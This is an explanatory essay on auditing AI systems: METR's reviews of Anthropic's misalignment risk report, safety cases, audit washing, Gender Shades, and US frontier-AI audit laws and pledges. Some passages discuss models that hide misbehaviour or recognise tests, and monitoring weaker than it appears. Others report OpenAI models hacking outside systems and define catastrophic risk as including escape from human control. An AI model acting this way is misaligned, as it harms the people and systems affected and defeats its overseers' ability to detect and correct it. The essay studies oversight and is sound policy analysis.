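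How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the checks were to catch a flaw. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the checks find nothing. If the checks would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%. If they would catch it 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

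### METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions after hearing its comments.

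Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its July 2026 models was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

The reviewers judged the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

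One can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, because there may be other grounds for the same conclusion. The difference matters most for the next model. If the July models were safe because they lacked certain abilities, that reason weakens as models become more capable. A sound argument that Anthropic's checks catch misbehaviour might also apply to a stronger model, but Jurkovic and colleagues found that argument inadequate.

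METR had reached a similar mixed conclusion in May about a different section, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

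The flaws in the May case were ordinary. Anthropic had asked staff how much they used the model, but METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. Checking the figures would have revealed the miscounted answer, but an auditor would have had to examine the argument to notice the overlooked possibility.

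A report to the public should therefore give the reviewer's views of the risk and of the case separately. METR gave both, which tells readers more than an accountant's single conclusion would. However, a company could quote the agreement and leave out the criticism.

More access can change what a reviewer disputes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the August report, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement about a fact as well as about how well the company had argued.

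Better drafting would not have fixed everything METR objected to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Anthropic has to argue for its methods as well as its results, whereas an engineer writing a safety case for a bridge can use agreed methods for calculating loads.

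### The Nimrod and the problem of wanting approval

People who write a safety case usually want to sell or operate the system it describes, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. The standard example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the fleet, in which it misjudged the danger in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started.

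Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while its customer, the Ministry of Defence, believed the task was complete. QinetiQ, a defence technology company the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

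Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind authors what they should be looking for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people close to the aircraft rather than by outside consultants. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further and argued that authors should try to show that the system is *unsafe*, since people tend to find what they set out to find.

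Anthropic's reports follow some of this advice. The August report lists four ways its argument could be wrong, including that the company's models may be better at hiding misbehaviour, or may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Two employees who were not among the main authors reviewed the 2025 pilot, and the company published their review alongside METR's. The August report also includes a review by Claude. Claude's review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence about whether Claude can be trusted. The report is also 186 pages long, which does not follow Haddon-Cave's advice to be short.

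METR read the case and criticised it, which QinetiQ failed to do at the Nimrod sign-off. But METR has no power to reject a case. An offshore operator has a strong reason to look for flaws in its own argument, because the regulator may find them and refuse permission. Anthropic does not need a regulator to accept its risk report before it uses a model.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risk (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. METR could therefore find the August argument inadequate without obliging Anthropic to act.

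## The accountability position: an audit must come from outside and have consequences

Some researchers, journalists and campaigners see a review that Anthropic is free to ignore as typical of the assessments companies arrange for themselves. They think an audit should be done by someone the company does not control, and that the company should face consequences if the result is bad. Their complaint predates modern AI, and its best-known version comes from a professor of accounting.

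### Power's ritual of verification

Michael Power of the London School of Economics published *The Audit Society* in 1997, after British governments had spread auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors of these bodies mostly checked the organisation's own system for controlling the work, and seldom the work itself. The system was quicker to check and left a paper trail, and organisations learned to produce the paperwork. Even if everyone involved was sincere, the public would feel reassured without learning much about whether a school taught well. If a scandal showed that the auditors had missed something, people usually called for more auditing.

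The hiring tool vendor's complaints procedure could pass such an audit. The auditor would find a written policy, a manager in charge and a log with no overdue cases. But the log contains few complaints because most rejected applicants never learn that software ranked them.

Power called auditing a "ritual of verification". Mökander interprets the phrase more favourably, suggesting that regular, open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust each other, even though no audit removes every risk. That trust is reasonable if the audit would have come out differently for a bad system, whereas a ritual reassures people whether the system is good or bad.

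Power interpreted institutions rather than measuring them, and his account only partly fits the audits under the Digital Services Act. The auditors relied on the platforms' own controls and benchmarks, as he would have predicted. But they also gave nearly every platform a negative opinion, which is unlikely to have reassured many people.

### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu discuss AI audit washing in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Like greenwashing, audit washing lets a company claim credit without doing the work. They think a poor audit can be worse than none, because it may excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

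One example in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to audit it. According to the paper, ORCAA reviewed the documents for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

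Sometimes an audit's criteria are weak. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Goodman and Tréhu object that the assessor measures the company against its own goals instead of an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken wiretapping law.

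A company can also test itself with a method borrowed from an outsider. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed its system was "100% accurate" for every demographic group under a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. But the lawsuits against Clearview were about how it had collected its photographs, which no accuracy test would cover.

Facebook's civil rights audit is harder to dismiss, because its auditors were willing to criticise their client. Under pressure from Congress and campaigners, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official. The final report, in July 2020, described Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook had not committed to following the auditors' recommendations. Rashad Robinson, whose organisation had pushed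 for the audit, compared such recommendations to a road map without a vehicle. After the report, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

So an honest report was not enough, because nobody with power over Facebook had to act on it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They prefer external audits, but only against credible standards, which they don't think industry can write.

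### Why outsiders

Raji and colleagues argue that a company's own auditors look for problems that matter to the company. A firm that makes policing software listens to the police, who are its customers, and may never hear from the people the police stop. Internal auditors may also hold back criticism to protect their careers. Google dismissed researchers from its AI ethics team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products.

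Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in other fields, from children's products to nursing homes. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who study AI usually have no such access, and some have received legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues propose giving access to vetted journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. This access could be limited, for instance to an interface that lets the auditor test a model without getting a copy.

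They also warn that an audit by an outside firm may work no differently from one the company does itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in the field, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and interviewed ten leading figures. Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that never happened, and 65% said they needed, but did not get, a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

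These figures are a little weaker than they look. The 80% includes any auditor whose advice a company has ever ignored, even if other clients followed it. Most respondents were American, and people who study or campaign about AI far outnumbered auditors. The auditors also disclosed little about their own work. Of the 43 who were asked for a link to their methods, only seven supplied any documents and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality.

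The Ada Lovelace Institute told NTIA that assessments are not themselves a form of accountability. It also makes the point less starkly in *AI assurance?* (2023), where it says that audits "can serve as accountability mechanisms" because they usually happen once a system is in use and can check its developers' claims. But it warns that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids it.

The institute describes an assessment that Google commissioned before launching software that recognises celebrities in pictures. The consultants recommended limiting the database to people who had chosen public attention. Nothing clearly required a second assessment, and the consultants did not later study how customers used the software. An assessment like this could support accountability if somebody later asked Google what it had done about the advice.

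### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of face analysis software. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which labeled each face as male or female. They then published the results with the companies' names.

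In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini put the same photographs through the companies' newer versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They published the comparison in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The largest changes were in the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
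| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies cut their error rates by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had error rates close to those the named companies started with. This suggests that naming a company makes it improve, and the timing supports this, since all three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit.

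The design cannot establish it, though. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit, so they may also have been improving, but from lower accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random. The new versions may also have improved more on these photographs than on other faces.

The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from the effect of information. The audit embarrassed the companies, but their engineers also learned about a fault from it, and they might have learned the same thing from a private letter. Amazon and Kairos are some evidence against this explanation, because their engineers could read about the same fault in the published paper and their systems still had it months later. But nobody had sent those two companies results for their own systems.

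The changes that followed the audits went beyond lower error rates. The US standards agency NIST had tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. In 2019 it measured them and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon paused police use of its product. Both decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, calls outside audits pivotal in galvanising this kind of advocacy. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender, even though it had greatly improved the feature's accuracy.

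### Which audits led to change

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked more widely for the consequences of audits. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined selected journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target for the purpose of accountability.

They found that academic audits often had unclear effects, and that journalists had the most impact. After investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners often got results through the courts. The ACLU won an order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Work by Foxglove, a British non-profit law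 firm, led the exam regulator to drop the algorithm it had used to grade A-levels.

The consultancies' audits produced fewer results. HireVue did stop using facial analysis, but only after a campaign group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Audits had more effect when they named a target and made specific demands. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the type of auditor and the timing of the audit mattered less. Insiders see more but their managers can overrule them, while outsiders can publish their findings but companies can ignore them. This supports only half of the accountability position, because the evidence that audits need consequences is better than the evidence that auditors must be outsiders.

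Even that evidence is biased, because Birhane and colleagues chose prominent news organisations and campaigners, whose successes are public. Researchers can't see when a vendor quietly repairs its tool after a confidential audit. Raji also co-authored this study, as well as *Outsider Oversight*, the survey of auditors and the Gender Shades follow-up, so these four works are not independent sources of evidence.

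Some later evidence suggests otherwise. The recruitment companies that the ICO audited accepted its recommendations, at least in part, without a newspaper campaign. However, the ICO is a regulator that can follow up with a compulsory notice, a power few consultants or journalists have.

EU law now gives outside auditors some help. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argued that the EU needed audits by researchers and civil society in addition to those provided for in the AI Act. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the EU fined X that December, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right to request data from the vendor of a hiring tool.

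Nobody has yet shown that commercial assurance does better. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence on whether current approaches work in the British public sector, and that many of them still rely on self-assessment.

### The opposite preference

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) avoid calling their method an "audit" because to them the word suggests something retrospective, punitive and compulsory for the company. They want "assurance" to be constructive and possibly voluntary, and to start before the system is built.

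They say an audit looks at what a system does, while assurance also looks at how the organisation made it. They take this distinction from accounting, though accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance. Their definition of "third party" is also unusually broad. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

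The assessor identifies people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the project, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a grid to rate each topic twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, one row covers whether the team considered how people currently do the job, and the next covers whether the AI system fits in with that work. Since the grid describes what a better rating would require, the organisation also learns what to improve.

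Kim and colleagues tried this on two systems. One was a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The researchers interviewed four employees, and a project leader among them said the business had pushed for the tool in order to show that it was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a public agency's system for allocating housing help, which was still in testing. One future user wanted to know how the model would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

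A test of the finished software would probably have missed both problems. But the researchers ran the pilots themselves, interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and did not collect data, performance results or documents. The pilots therefore tried out how the method assesses process, but hardly how it assesses outcomes. Six experts were mostly favourable after a ten-minute presentation, though one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. Part of their funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance.

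They also worry that companies will use assurance for show. They suggest studying whether regularly publishing the reports would put pressure on companies, which is close to what the critics of assurance want.

### Improvement, blame and candour

An assessor who wants to improve a system needs people to talk freely. The designer who admitted that nobody wanted the document tool spoke on condition of anonymity, and might have said less to someone preparing a public report.

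Fear of blame can also stop a company from auditing itself. An internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that firms avoid investigating their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then at AI Now, said that lawyers blocked internal audits so that companies could plausibly deny knowing about harm. Goodman and Tréhu cite a proposal to protect companies from liability for what their internal audits find. This protection might encourage a hiring vendor to test its tool, but it could also leave a rejected applicant without a remedy when the tests showed discrimination.

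Secrecy can also hide poor auditing. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PwC's inspections of factory working conditions, which found that inspectors had missed major violations, partly because managers screened what the inspectors saw. Because the reports were confidential, other researchers and campaigners could not check them.

The evidence on publishing inspection results is mixed. In Berlin, food businesses complied better with safety rules once their results had to be public. But a study of restaurant grading in ten American jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and in at least one case the scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

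Aviation partly separates learning from mistakes and punishing them. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The US body that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. The firm can therefore be fairly open with inspectors and still has a reason to act. Buolamwini and Gebru did something similar on a smaller scale when they shared their results with the audited companies shortly before publishing them.

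If a vendor finds a fault before selling its tool, it could reasonably have the same chance to fix it. But suppose that for two years the tool has been marking down nurses who trained abroad. If the vendor corrected the fault within the 12 months, the finding would stay secret, and the nurses would never learn that they might have a claim. Fixing a system should not be enough to let a vendor withhold the finding from people the system has already harmed.

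## Audits of frontier developers in United States law and pledges

American law on the largest AI developers is moving slowly towards audits that the public can read. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require these companies to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the requirement does not begin until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House looser audits, and lawmakers in Congress and California have drafted stricter requirements.

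### Why lawmakers chose the word "audit"

Supporters of these laws usually begin with an analogy to financial auditing. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to the firms that check the accounts of Apple and IBM. Those firms stake their reputations on the figures they approve, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The group commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified on bills in California, so the comparison reached the people writing the laws. The Enron case only partly supports the comparison, because the risk of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts.

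A California bill that predates the Illinois law, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). California later enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure instead of audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois's audits as a shift from transparency to verification.

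Other people avoid choosing a word. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a digital rights group's overview, treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related, and calls all of them third-party assessment. The clauses differ more than the labels do:

| | California and New York | Illinois | Draft federal Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
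| Who must comply | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | The six companies that signed |
| Outside assessor | None required | An independent third party that the developer hires | A licensed organisation that the developer hires | An auditor or evaluator that the developer hires |
| What the assessor checks | Not applicable | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework | The same, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Whether its safety controls work |
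| Who sees the report | The public sees the developer's own reports | The public and the state, with redactions | A federal AI centre, and state attorneys general who opt in | A committee of the company's board |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | None |

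The state laws and the federal draft cover only catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Nobody would audit the hiring tool under these laws. If the vendor built it on a frontier model, the model's developer would face an audit, but the auditor would have no reason to look at how the tool ranks nurses.

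### California's disclosure law and the proposed ASSURE Act

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating this in the summary.

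According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and face civil penalties if they break the law. Officials can therefore compare a developer's public claims with its reports to the state, but SB 53 does not provide an auditor to check whether either is true.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this design. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. It relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on government to check what they disclose. Ziosi and her co-authors do not think the law is enough, and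 want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Checks on frontier developers have been weak so far. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained in *ASSURE Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for reporting, even the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about those incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them, so SB 53 may have missed the most important evidence it was meant to produce that year.

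Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026 to close such gaps. It is still a bill, and legislators may change it. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so those companies would not choose their own assessors. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

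*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a supporter's commentary on the bill's text, adds that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the current threshold. The state's attorney general is among the bill's sponsors, and some OpenAI employees have welcomed it.

The headline of Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) calls the evaluators auditors, but the two jobs can differ a good deal. An annual auditor mostly reviews decisions the company has already made, while an evaluator inside the company might learn of a risky release in time to object. American bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks for a similar reason.

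### The Illinois audit

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, resembles SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the New York law, like SB 53, does not require an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. For the same reason, the Illinois audit requirement will probably apply to every large developer that continues to operate in Illinois.

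The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he told reporters that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

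The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accountancy, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules for auditing accounts. The term has no settled meaning for AI models, so the first auditors will have to decide which of those rules apply.

The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it can restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. An auditor without copies may find it hard to defend a negative finding later.

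The audit covers compliance with the Act's main section, which largely means checking whether the developer did what its own framework promised. For example, if a developer promises to test each new model on questions about biological weapons and to delay releasing any that gets more than 80% right, the auditor would check that the developer ran the test and respected the limit. Illinois sets no limit of its own, so the auditor does not have to judge whether 80% is too high. A developer that promised less would have an easier audit, much like a platform that sets itself an easy benchmark under the EU's Digital Services Act.

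The same section might widen the audit, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer has publicly called a model safe, an auditor checking compliance with that clause would have to consider the developer's grounds for saying so, but a cautious auditor might only confirm that the published test results match the internal ones.

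The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

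The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. Officials who ask for the report are entitled to see it only "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests. The legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the audit provisions do not explain how.

A bad report does not by itself require the developer to change anything. The Attorney General would have to bring a case, and nobody else can sue. The maximum penalty for a later violation is $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its revenue.

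### Licensed auditors in Virginia and Congress

Illinois leaves each developer to find an auditor that meets the law's description, whereas Virginia considered having the state vouch for auditors. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would originally have added "independent verification organizations" to the state's legal code, under its information technology agency. Legislators reduced the bill to a study before the governor signed it in April. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea, still welcomed the outcome.

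The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether such a scheme would work, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist. If the commission favoured the scheme, it also had to consider licensing the assessors. The study covers both AI models and applications, but it considers only standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so a discriminatory hiring tool would probably fall outside it too.

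The most detailed version of the idea is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. They had not formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo a review every six months.

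The draft defines "audit and assessment" as a single review with two parts. In the audit, the organisation checks whether the developer complied with the law. In the assessment, it judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. They are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Illinois does not expressly require this second judgement.

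That calculation is demanding because it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure reliably. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion. If it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion and it fails. An accountant might doubt whether such a test counts as a suitable criterion at all. The test would also accept a considerable chance of catastrophe if the benefits were large enough.

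The draft is stronger on access and follow-up. It gives the organisation access to staff and computer systems, whereas Illinois mentions only materials, and the report must state any significant limit on access. Thirty days after the review, the developer must tell the Center what it plans to fix and attach the organisation's signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If the organisation learns between reviews that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. This duty would make frequent changes to a model less of a problem than they were for KPMG at TikTok.

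The consequences of a bad assessment are less clear. The draft sets fines for failing to hire an organisation, refusing it access, withholding the follow-up report, not keeping records or misrepresenting the findings. It also sets fines for developers that break their own frameworks, but it lists no fine for having inadequate safeguards or ignoring advice to improve them. The Center could make rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Another clause says that if a company gives the Center information, governments cannot use it "to regulate an activity of such entity". The draft does not explain how this fits with the Center's duty to refer audit findings for enforcement.

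The public would see less than in Illinois, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the Center would publish only periodic summaries of its findings across the industry. The draft would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. Lawyers would probably dispute how much of the Illinois audit survived. The ban and the federal audits would both expire three years after enactment, which would leave time for four or five rounds of audits.

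### The White House accord

The companies did not wait for Congress. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
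2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

American listed companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of directors. But the outside audit firm belongs to a regulated profession and follows published rules. The accord uses "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably and, as Desai complained, does not define the qualifications or independence that either needs.

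In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan set out in full. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

The auditor therefore arrives a month before the standards. This could be useful if the auditor helps the company see what the standards should cover, though it would then be checking the company against standards it had helped to write. The September accord describes an outsider who assesses the company's controls, but the December statement describes someone who monitors "model safety", and an auditor hired for one task might never do the other.

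### Pledges compared with laws

Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The practical argument for a pledge is that it can take effect faster than a law. The companies gave themselves three months to hire auditors, while Illinois allowed almost eighteen months between signing its law and starting the audits. A pledge is also easier to revise. CDT notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design, and a law passed now could require companies to keep using methods that turn out to be poor. The accord allows that laws may follow, so the pledge might serve as a trial.

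But the accord does not cover companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and a signatory that dismisses a critical auditor breaks no rule. Its first two layers also rely on managers listening to their own staff. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

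Ziosi and her co-authors agree with the administration that companies should design their own precautions while knowledge is changing so fast. They disagree with it about who should check the companies, because their argument requires a government that can verify what companies tell it. The accord's auditors should start work about a year before those in Illinois, so they could provide the first evidence of whether audits of frontier developers find anything. Their reports will go to a committee of each company's own board, and none of the four layers gives a regulator or the public a right to read them.

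## Who chooses and pays the assessor, and who is liable for errors

The developers that signed the White House accord will each choose and hire their own auditor, and the accord does not define independence. Illinois and the EU's Digital Services Act set some conditions on independence but let the company choose and pay the auditor. Accountants have worked this way for more than a century, relying on professional rules to keep auditors honest. Critics doubt that an assessor can hold its own customer to account.

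Both sides accept that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. They disagree about how much harm the conflict does and whether rules can contain it. AI audits are too new to settle this, but other industries offer some good evidence.

### How a paying client can influence the report

Suppose the hiring vendor asks three firms to bid for an audit. If one is known for giving its clients failing results, the vendor can pick another. Over time, lenient firms win more work, even if nobody offers a bribe.

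The vendor decides each year whether to rehire the assessor, so a critical report may cost the assessor future fees. An assessor that also sells the vendor consulting has even more to lose, and it may end up judging its own work. For example, if it helped design the vendor's bias tests, it is unlikely to call them useless.

The vendor can also keep the audit's scope narrow, for instance by asking the auditor to check whether the vendor ran its bias tests but not whether the tests were any good.

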